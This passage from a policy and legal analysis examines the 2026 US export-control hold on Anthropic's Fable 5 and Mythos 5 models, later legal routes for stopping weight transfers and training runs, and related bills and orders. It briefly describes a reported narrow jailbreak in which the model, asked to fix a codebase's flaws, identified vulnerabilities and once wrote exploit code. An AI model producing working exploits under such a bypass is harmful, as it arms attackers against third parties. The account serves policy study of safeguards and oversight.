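The government has not published its evidence for the cutoff, including the technical evaluation behind it, or its criteria for restoring access. Lutnick named the kind of risk that the regulation requires, diversion to foreign military intelligence, but neither news agency reported any supporting facts from the letter. When Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified to a House committee in July, he would not confirm that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone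 call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

### How serious was the bypass?

David Sacks, an adviser to the President who previously led AI policy at the White House, gave the government's account on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon operable, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the administration then "reluctantly" imposed the control, Tom's Hardware reported. An unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause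 access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company considered this a narrow jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a single specific behavior. It said no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. According to Anthropic, the flaws the model identified were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without being jailbroken.

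Two and a half weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. When Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested on the exploit reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker system. If these results are right, taking Fable offline did not deprive attackers of any capability that the reported technique offered.

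Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but some outsiders supported it. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions ordinary defenders ask, and that the government's response seemed out of proportion. However, Mayer Brown cites public reports that the method gave access to abilities such as finding previously unknown ("zero-day") flaws and writing working exploits for them. That conflicts with Anthropic's description, and only the full report and test records could settle the matter.

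The news site Semafor also reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak, but it could not establish what evidence they had. According to Nolan, Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

The two sides disagree less about the refusal than it seems. Anthropic did decline to withdraw Fable when officials asked. But security experts told the Financial Times that fixing the problem would take weeks, so when officials said "fix it or withdraw it" that Friday afternoon, withdrawal was the only option. Officials reportedly later demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a rule that assumed perfect safeguards might leave no useful frontier models.

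Still, the officials had a reasonable argument for acting before they knew how bad the bypass was. Anthropic described Mythos as better at hacking than any other model and almost any human expert, and Fable made the same model available to hundreds of millions of people. A technique that exposes minor flaws might expose serious ones a few days later, after other people have worked on it. Anthropic also expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak. Comparing the first results with those of weaker models shows that the known technique was harmless, but not how far a determined attacker could have extended it.

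This does not explain why the letter also covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations. The reason may be an earlier dispute over which organizations had access. The government had approved a list of 111, many overseas, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic cut it off when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If so, part of the government already wanted the controls when Amazon's report prompted the decision.

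### How access returned

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. Talks reached an impasse on Tuesday, but two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal.

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to the organizations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so for four days some users had access to Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while nobody outside Anthropic had access to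 the safer Fable 5. That difference makes sense if officials were mainly concerned with who the users were.

Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the technique in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, it blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that researchers from CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If so, the government's testers thought well of the safeguards that were in place when Lutnick sent his first letter.

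On June 30 Lutnick told Anthropic that a license was "no longer required" for either model, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned worldwide the next day. In return, Lutnick expected Anthropic to search for security problems and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to contribute to standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

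Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised to give officials access to the model and its safeguards before a broad release, and to provide staff to help test them. It also promised to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, provide a substantial amount of computing power for government testing and research, and work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would account for how much an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the technique works for, how much effort it takes and how easily others could find it. The two sides had no agreed measure of this kind on June 12.

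Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions after the license requirement ended, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on admitting others. Officials so kept a say in who could use the model, but now by agreement with the company.

### A hold without published rules

The episode fits the definition of a hold well. Access stopped while officials examined a suspected danger, and it returned without any finding of fault. Officials didn't allege a violation, and they would have struggled to find one, since no published rule required a license for Fable when Anthropic released it. In an ordinary detention, BIS enforces an existing restriction, but here the same letter created the restriction and stopped the activity. Congress has never expressly granted the Commerce Department the power to halt an AI service because it is dangerous, but the department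 in effect exercised that power.

Unlike a temporary denial order, Lutnick's letter had no end date. The department announced no standard that Anthropic had to meet, no timetable and no hearing. Amodei and his staff could argue their case by phone on June 12 and in frequent meetings afterwards, but only to the administration that had imposed the restriction. Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless" and argued that Congress should set standards and a process if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off. Anthropic similarly accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statute with a transparent and fair procedure.

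The lack of a standard also made it hard to rule out a worse motive. Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon over a separate blacklisting, and the order did not cover OpenAI's models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that his department had been right to drop the company. Sacks denied any connection to that dispute, and an administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. That is a plausible reason to treat Anthropic differently, but the government could have supported it by publishing the threshold.

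In one respect the hold worked as it should, because it ended soon after the government tested a fix. Sacks had said at the start that the administration wanted this. But the terms also included computing power for government research and early access to future models, which had little to do with the bypass Amazon had reported. Anthropic was in a poor position to refuse, because its best public product was offline while its rivals' products were not, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Several news outlets also attributed the reversal to criticism from the industry and fear of foreign competition. The public record doesn't show how much the successful test contributed to the reversal and how much the bargain did.

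### How companies, allies and Congress reacted

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration in an open letter to lift the restrictions. They objected that defenders were using these models to find flaws before attackers did. One person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime" in which no company would dare to cross the White House. OpenAI's agreement to delay GPT-5.6 supports that view. The company announced on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, that only a small group of partners would get the model at first. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned instead that AI companies might become less open with officials about what their models can do.

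One customer, Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US on June 23 because its developers included Canadians working in Canada. It called the harm to its business "existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion dropped the case after access returned, so the court never ruled on whether the letter was lawful. Legion's lawyers confirm the withdrawal in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

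Allied governments lost access too. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, was evaluating the models when it lost access. The order therefore shut out one of the few public bodies able to give an independent opinion on the bypass. The European Commission, which had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, said that it was assessing the consequences for its citizens and that the controls should not be discriminatory. At the G7 summit in France, President Emmanuel Macron warned in front of President Trump that if the United States could cut off access overnight, American AI companies would suffer, as would the economies that depend on them. Other French politicians called for Europe to build its own models.

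On June 18, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions, published in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence there was of a military intelligence risk, whether officials had tested other models against the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice procedure that section 4817 requires for identifying an emerging technology.

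Kessler said at the July hearing that other departments had not conducted a review and did not need to, because an "is informed" letter does not require the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy Departments that a license application does. That describes the usual practice for such letters, but it doesn't settle whether section 4817 requires more. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies.

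### Use of the tool after July

Kessler made clear that BIS might use such letters again. Representative Ami Bera asked him how the government could make the next developer cooperate, given that the June executive order is voluntary. Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of a model whose developer ignores the order's procedure, and that companies are now aware of this. So the threat of another letter may be enough to make a company delay a release.

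The House members had also asked whether other AI developers had received equivalent letters. Outsiders can't easily find out, because such letters are private. The public learned of the June 12 letter from Axios, which first reported it, and from Anthropic's statement.

For its next major AI measure, the November rule on chips and foreign data centers, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used a published regulation instead. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to every company in the same position and invites public comment for 60 days. It does not restrict access to models such as Fable, but it formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had set export controls on some model weights, though BIS had never enforced it.

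## Can the US stop a transfer of model weights?

US officials can order a company not to send model weights abroad, but since November 2026 no published rule has required a license specifically for weights. Their authority is clearest when the weights themselves leave the country. It is doubtful when a foreign customer only uses a model on an American server, and it mostly ends once a developer has published the weights.

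These differences come from a few definitions in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers.

| Term | Meaning in the EAR | Application to weights |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, or for related tasks such as repair | Weights arguably fit, and BIS classified them here in 2025 |
| Software | One or more programs, meaning instructions that a computer can carry out | Weights fit less well, because they are numbers that a program reads |
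| Export | Sending an item out of the United States in any manner, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country | Covers an upload to a foreign server and a drive in a suitcase |
| Release | Revealing technology or source code to a foreign person through inspection or through an oral or written exchange | Covers giving someone a copy of the file |
| Published | Available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, for example on an open website | Takes the weights outside the EAR |

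### Sending weights to a server abroad

Unpublished weights made in the United States are subject to the EAR, and transmitting them to a server in another country is an export. Only some exports require a license. BIS's Commerce Control List covers items that need one for particular countries. Everything else subject to the EAR is classed as EAR99 and can be sent to most of the world without a license. Exporters still need a license to send EAR99 items to embargoed countries, to parties on BIS's blacklists or for certain uses, including weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence.

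Most frontier weights now appear to belong to this residual class, unless a model fits another entry on the list. A California developer can therefore copy its best model to its own data center in Ireland without applying for a license. To stop the transfer, officials must show that the recipient or use is forbidden, or send an "is informed" letter that creates a license requirement.

The EAR also do not treat a transfer as an export if the sender encrypts the file end to end to the required standard and does not deliberately store it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. This exclusion is more useful for storing weights than for running a model, because someone has to decrypt the weights before the model can run. Giving a foreign person the key, knowing that it will unlock the weights, requires the same license as giving that person the weights. Officials investigating a suspicious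 upload may therefore learn more from who holds the key than from where the server is.

### Giving a foreign employee access

Under the deemed-export rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if an American developer gives a Chinese engineer in San Francisco a copy of controlled technology, the law treats that as an export to China. Green card holders, refugees and people with asylum do not count as foreign persons under the rule.

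The deemed export rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Handing weights to the engineer is therefore a deemed export if they are technology, but it might not be if a court regarded them as part of an executable program. BIS settled the question in 2025 by listing weights as technology, but it has since deleted that entry.

The engineer's role also matters, because someone who can download the file can receive the weights, while someone who only prompts the finished model does not see them. BIS explained when it revised its definitions in 2016 that a theoretical possibility of access is not a release. A company that must keep weights from some staff can therefore restrict permissions and keep access logs without barring those people from the building.

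Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights could exclude some of the researchers a developer needs to fix the problem that worries the government. In the long run, the control could also make it harder for American companies to recruit abroad.

### The rule that listed model weights

BIS has put model weights on the control list only once, as entry 4E091 in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. BIS believed at the time that no existing model met the criteria.

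Exporters would have needed a license to send the weights to any country. BIS intended to approve most applications for 18 foreign destinations, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and to refuse most others, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). The rule also applied to weights that a foreign company had trained abroad on certain chips subject to US controls. A French company that trained a large enough model on Nvidia chips in France could have needed American permission to send the weights to Brazil.

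Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models trained with less computation than the most powerful published model. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have become exempt. BIS was evidently trying not to restrict American companies' exports of models weaker than those anyone could download. But training computation is only a rough measure of what a model can do, so the rule could have exempted a smaller model with unusually dangerous abilities.

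The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and companies were due to comply with most of it from May 15. A few days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. One version of its press release said that it had "announced" a rescission, and another said that it had "initiated" one. Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office, which is earlier than the official documents indicate.

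Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the matter. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not completed the procedure for removing it. It also concluded that the refusal to enforce it was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. In November 2026, BIS issued a notice to "formalize the rescission" it had announced in May 2025. The notice took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so the weight control was law for 22 months.

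When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the regulations still required a license for the most advanced weights, but the department relied on other provisions. Enforcing the license requirement would have meant reversing the department's own policy, and the requirement would not have applied to ordinary customers, who never receive the weights.

BIS has not replaced the entry. According to Holland & Knight, the November rule removed both 4E091 and the provision on foreign-trained weights, and its new license requirements cover chips, servers and related software and technology. Apart from the Anthropic letter, BIS is not publicly known to have restricted any model since the start of June.

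### Letting a foreign customer query a hosted model

A customer in Paris who queries a model in Virginia has only remote access to it, and BIS has long treated similar services as outside the EAR. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the agency's guidance that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. The guidance concerns rented computing power, but the same reasoning fits a hosted model, since the customer can use it without getting a copy.

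The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access alongside exports, and require licenses and impose penalties for it. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that cloud companies had built their compliance systems over nearly twenty years on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export.

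The US Congress's *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network connection to access an item under US jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's physical location. The access must be purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent, and the Secretary of Commerce must determine that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The House was mainly concerned about Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad, but the definition could also cover a hosted model, because export law uses "item" for software and technology as well as goods. It could also cover a French engineer in Chicago who uses a server in Virginia, because it doesn't require the user to be abroad.

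The bill would not restrict any model by itself. Officials would still have to impose a license requirement, by rule or otherwise, and keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, though the committees could not veto them. The Senate sent the bill to its Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still lists it there. WilmerHale confirmed in mid-November that the bill had not become law. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

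Critics of the Anthropic letter can argue that the House would not have voted for this power if the department already had it. BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought the law had to change. But one chamber's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant when it passed ECRA in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt. BIS's guidance is a bigger problem for the government, because companies relied on it for years.

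BIS regulated remote access to chips without waiting for the Senate. Its November rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies applies above the equivalent of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. The agency's authority is stronger for the part that covers exporters, because ECRA clearly applies to physically sending chips abroad.

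The rule can affect hosted models indirectly. Holland & Knight reports that the rule counts computing power that a customer from another country uses to train models for a Chinese company or to provide models to one. A data center could therefore need a license for its next shipment of chips because it serves a Singaporean AI company with many Chinese clients. Officials could use the license requirement to slow the AI company's growth, but the rule does not let them order the company to stop answering queries.

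ECRA already allows BIS to control what Americans do to support foreign military and intelligence services, even if no item changes hands. BIS could use this power to forbid an American developer from serving a particular Chinese military intelligence unit, but applying it to every foreign customer of a general-purpose chatbot would be much harder.

A future order could disrupt Americans less. HSF Kramer notes that during the June dispute Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the government's directive. With reliable data on both, a developer could block foreign users without switching the model off for everyone.

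### When the model's answer is the export

The government could also restrict hosted models by arguing that some of their answers are exports, even if access to the models is not. Technology under the EAR includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If a model gives a user abroad detailed instructions for making such an item, the developer has arguably exported the instructions, just as if one of its engineers had emailed them. Rozenshtein thinks the definition may cover answers that would help an adversary carry out cyberattacks.

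The Commerce Control List gives this argument some support, because it includes technology for developing certain "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defenses. A working design for such a tool might qualify, but an explanation of how firewalls work or an answer that only repeats published material would not. The list also makes exceptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents, so defenders could lawfully receive much of what they ask for.

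The argument therefore supports restricting particular answers, which a developer can do with filters. To justify blocking all foreign access, officials would have to show that the filters do not work well enough and that a narrower measure would fail. Rozenshtein notes that Anthropic and the government disagreed about this in June.

### Publishing weights, and the right to publish code

Model weights that a developer posts on a public website are outside the EAR, provided that anyone may copy and share them. Some models described as open may not qualify because their licenses restrict further distribution. The EAR does not require an export license for weights that do qualify, so officials cannot use it to stop people abroad from downloading them.

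BIS could extend its controls to published weights by regulation, as it has done for other published files. Some published encryption software remains subject to the EAR until its developer notifies the government, and since 2020 BIS has kept control of certain files for 3D-printed firearms even after someone posts them online. Officials might also send the developer a letter requiring a license just before a planned release, while the weights are still unpublished. The developer would probably object that the government was licensing speech, and cite two cases about encryption code.

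Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and officials told him he needed an export license. A divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and its neighbors, ruled for him in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). It held that source code can be expression because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That made the license requirement a prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before publication. The panel found it unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to justify a refusal promptly in court. But the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the court could rule again. The opinion therefore does not bind any judge, though lawyers can still use its reasoning.

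*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still good law in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three other states. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but held that the government may regulate what code does when a computer runs it. Such a regulation must serve a substantial public interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and must not burden speech much more than necessary. The court did not decide whether the export rules met this test, because the government had since changed them.

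The First Amendment arguments for protecting source code are weaker for model weights. People read source code to learn how a program works, but they learn little from reading the numbers that make up a model. Weights are more like object code, and the *Bernstein* panel left open whether the First Amendment protects that. However, researchers publish weights so that others can examine and modify the model, and the Supreme Court held in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that spreading information is speech. A court would probably give open publication some protection and apply a test like the one in *Junger*. The government could then win with good evidence that a model would help people attack power grids, but it would struggle if it had only a general fear of foreign competition.

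The faults that the *Bernstein* panel identified would matter most for an "is informed" letter with no end date or published standard, and much less if a company were secretly copying its weights to one foreign buyer. The law has long restricted private exports of technical information, and a developer that hides a transfer can hardly claim to be contributing to public debate.

### Stopping a suspected transfer

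Suppose officials receive a tip on a Friday evening that someone at a California developer is about to send a model's weights to a Shenzhen company with military customers. The fastest step is to call the developer. If the suspect is an employee acting alone, the company will want to protect its most valuable property and can withdraw that person's access within minutes, without officials having to use any legal power.

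If the company itself may be behind the transfer, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send it an "is informed" letter without going to court first. BIS has this authority under the Export Control Reform Act and the Export Administration Regulations' controls on dangerous uses and users. The letter can forbid unlicensed transfers to a destination such as Shenzhen and, if BIS words it widely enough, to other destinations and foreign employees. Deliberately violating it is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. BIS could also seek a temporary denial order if it has evidence that a violation is imminent. Neither measure physically blocks the transfer, and an ordinary "is informed" letter does not cover transfers between two American companies within the United States.

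Agents can ask a federal judge for a search warrant under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. They need probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime, or property used or intended for use in one. Attempting or conspiring to violate export law is also a crime, so agents can seek a warrant before the weights are sent. The warrant can allow them to seize laptops and drives. If they only copy the data, as investigators often do, the suspect keeps the original and can send it later.

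A restraining order addresses the transfer more directly, but the government needs a suitable legal basis. ECRA provides for forfeiture after a criminal conviction, and the federal forfeiture procedure in section 853 of title 21 allows a judge to restrain the property before the conviction. In an emergency, the judge can issue an order lasting up to 14 days on probable cause, without hearing the owner. Congress designed this procedure to stop defendants from hiding or spending their assets, so officials would have to persuade the judge that it also covers copying a file. The government would have a better option if the weights were stolen, because the Attorney General can seek an injunction against trade secret theft. In extraordinary circumstances, the developer can also ask a court to seize the stolen copy without warning the thief.

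Officials may instead turn to the cloud provider that stores the weights. Under the Stored Communications Act, they can require it to preserve a customer's records for 90 days, but the customer can still log in and send the file. A judge who has issued a warrant may be able to use the All Writs Act, a general statute from 1789, to order the provider to help carry it out by freezing the account, although companies have contested how much help courts can require under the Act. BIS can also warn the provider that an export violation is about to occur. The EAR forbid anyone to store, forward or service an item with that knowledge, so a provider that keeps working for the customer risks a penalty. The warning works only if the transfer would be a violation, which for unlisted weights requires a forbidden destination, recipient or use, or an earlier letter from BIS.

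If the weights have only reached an American provider's data center in Frankfurt, the provider can still block the account from the United States. But a full copy could reach a machine controlled by the company in Shenzhen in less than half an hour, and after that none of these measures can retrieve it. Nor can they retrieve weights that the developer has published and strangers have downloaded. Officials can then prosecute anyone who broke the law and try to cut the recipient off from the chips it needs to run the model.

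## Does any US statute allow officials to stop a training run?

No federal statute specifically gives an agency the power to suspend AI training. Export law covers chips and weights when they leave the country, but a training run in an American data center crosses no border and needs no license. Perez, writing in October 2026, found that Congress had created no federal regime for stopping AI systems. The Institute for Law & AI had earlier asked whether existing laws would let the government track and license the creation of frontier models, and its short answer was "no". That survey dates from the Biden administration and concerns a permanent licensing system, a bigger step than a temporary hold.

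Officials can still stop some training runs under laws that Congress passed for other purposes. Their chances of doing so depend mostly on who the customer is and whether anyone has committed a crime, and much less on how dangerous the model may be.

### Changes up to December 2026

None of the steps the government took on AI in the autumn of 2026 gave officials the power to stop a training run. BIS's November rule restricts the computing power that foreign data centers provide to Chinese companies. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, began work in October and told AI companies to report incidents. Reporting an incident doesn't oblige a company to stop a training run.

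The task force also oversees a voluntary accord between the administration and six companies. On December 3 they agreed on dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to hire an external auditor by December 31 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by January 31, 2027. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that the task force set the December 31 deadline, while the White House said the companies had agreed to it. The White House version fits a voluntary accord better. A company could keep training against its auditor's advice without breaking the law, though it would be breaking a promise.

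The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in Congress, would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as it became law, according to Hashim and colleagues. The bill from Sanders and Casar would ban training, modifying or fine-tuning any system above 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The AI Kill Switch Act would not apply to models still in training.

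None of these bills is law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and their majorities take over in January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts more pressure for frontier AI rules but says their scope and timing are uncertain because a Republican president would have to sign them.

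### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the main executive order on frontier AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Section 3 directs several agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, by which time most of the training is usually over.

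Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. This prevents officials from basing a license requirement on section 3, but it doesn't stop them from using another law. The Standard overstates the clause when it describes the order as ruling out mandatory licensing. Section 5(a) leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact, so the Commerce Department could restrict Anthropic's models ten days later under export law without contradicting the order. A developer also couldn't sue to enforce section 3(c), because the order creates no rights against the government.

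According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), an earlier draft of the order would reportedly have asked for access up to 90 days before release. The law firm also notes that the order doesn't specify what happens to a developer that refuses to take part, which leaves agencies room to create incentives. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline. Whether or not a developer takes part, an official who learns of a dangerous run can't use the order to stop it.

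Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. It creates no new offense, and training a model is not an offense under any of these laws.

### The indirect routes

That leaves powers over foreign customers, crimes, consumer protection and infrastructure. The President's emergency powers, including IEEPA and the DPA, are a separate matter.

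| Route | Trigger | Who decides | What would actually stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export limits on US persons' support | The work could help certain foreign weapons programs or military intelligence | BIS, by letter or rule | The provider's service to that customer |
| Search warrant | Probable cause to believe that the machines contain evidence or were tools of a crime | A federal judge | Whatever runs on the machines that agents remove |
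| Injunction against fraud | A fraud that is continuing or about to happen | A federal judge, at the Attorney General's request | The fraud, and the run only if it is part of the fraud |
| FTC preliminary injunction | Reason to believe that a company is deceiving consumers or treating them unfairly | A federal judge, at the FTC's request | The deceptive or unfair practice |
| Electricity order | An emergency on the grid | The Secretary of Energy | Possibly the power supply to a whole site |
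| Communications order | War, the threat of war or, for radio, another national emergency | The President | Outside connections, but not the computation |

### Training for a foreign customer

Officials have the best route to stopping a training run when an American company trains the model for someone abroad or rents them the chips. Most export controls restrict the movement of an item, but section 744.6 of the EAR restricts what "US persons", including companies, do. They need a license to support the development of missiles or nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or the military intelligence operations of certain countries, including China and Russia. "Support" is extremely broad, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and includes any contract or service that the person knows may assist one of these activities.

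In May 2025, BIS issued guidance on how this applies to AI, warning that a US person may need a license if it knows that its work will help train a model for a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS did not say that every training run for a Chinese company needs a license.

The November 2026 rule requires no military purpose, but it applies only to chips abroad. BIS (2026) announced it as a measure against "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". WilmerHale notes that it covers exports to any foreign country, and *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, 2026) quotes the rule's reference to "overseas data centers".

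Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license. Morrison Foerster reports that those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". That threatens their supply of new chips, but a training run on the chips they already have could continue in the meantime. WilmerHale says the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition these licenses would lift, so an operator might dispute that it needs one.

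BIS also claims that some of this rented computing was already illegal. Since 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that BIS now interprets those words to include chips that stay in Malaysia while a Chinese company uses them over a network. The article says this surprised the industry, which had good reason to think otherwise given BIS's earlier guidance on cloud services. WilmerHale describes a narrower interpretation, under which the 2023 requirement applies when the Chinese company buys the chips or uses more than half of a data center's computing power.

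### Example: a foreign-owned customer on rented chips

Suppose a Delaware company with a Chinese parent rents 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips in a Virginia data center for a 60-day training run. On day 20, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) receives evidence that the finished model will sort intercepted communications for a Chinese military intelligence unit.

The November rule doesn't help officials, because the chips are in Virginia. If the 4,000 chips were in Malaysia, they would be far above the rule's threshold of roughly 760, and BIS would not need to prove a military purpose. This is odd, since American officials can reach a building in Virginia much more easily than one in Malaysia.

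Section 744.6 does apply, because the cloud provider is a US person. BIS can send the provider an "is informed" letter requiring a license for any further work for this customer. BIS doesn't have to prove the military purpose first, because the regulation allows such a letter when an activity "could involve" forbidden support. The provider can cut off the customer's access to the chips the same day, with 40 days of the run left. If it keeps working for the customer without a license, it risks criminal penalties.

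Section 744.6 covers services even when no item moves. Under BIS's old guidance, supplying computing power is not an export, but that guidance concerns the movement of items. If the provider cited it, the objection would be much weaker here than it was for Anthropic's hosted models.

The letter should also cover the last checkpoint, which is probably on the provider's storage. Otherwise the customer could download the unfinished model and continue training it elsewhere. Sending it to a military intelligence user in China would require a license even without the letter, but the customer could first move it to another American data center under a different name. BIS could also write to the customer, a Delaware company, because any company organized under American law is a US person, whoever owns it. For the same reason, the customer could not escape section 744.6 by buying its own chips in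 the United States.

The hardest part would be proving that a model is meant for military intelligence. Section 744.6 covers military intelligence, not the armed forces in general, so a model that plans tank maintenance might not qualify. A general-purpose model would be even harder to classify, since the same weights could answer customers' questions for a bank and analyze intercepted messages. A provider that sees only billing records and hardware use can't tell which use a model is for. BIS would need information about the customer, such as a contract or correspondence with a military intelligence unit.

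### Search warrants and seized servers

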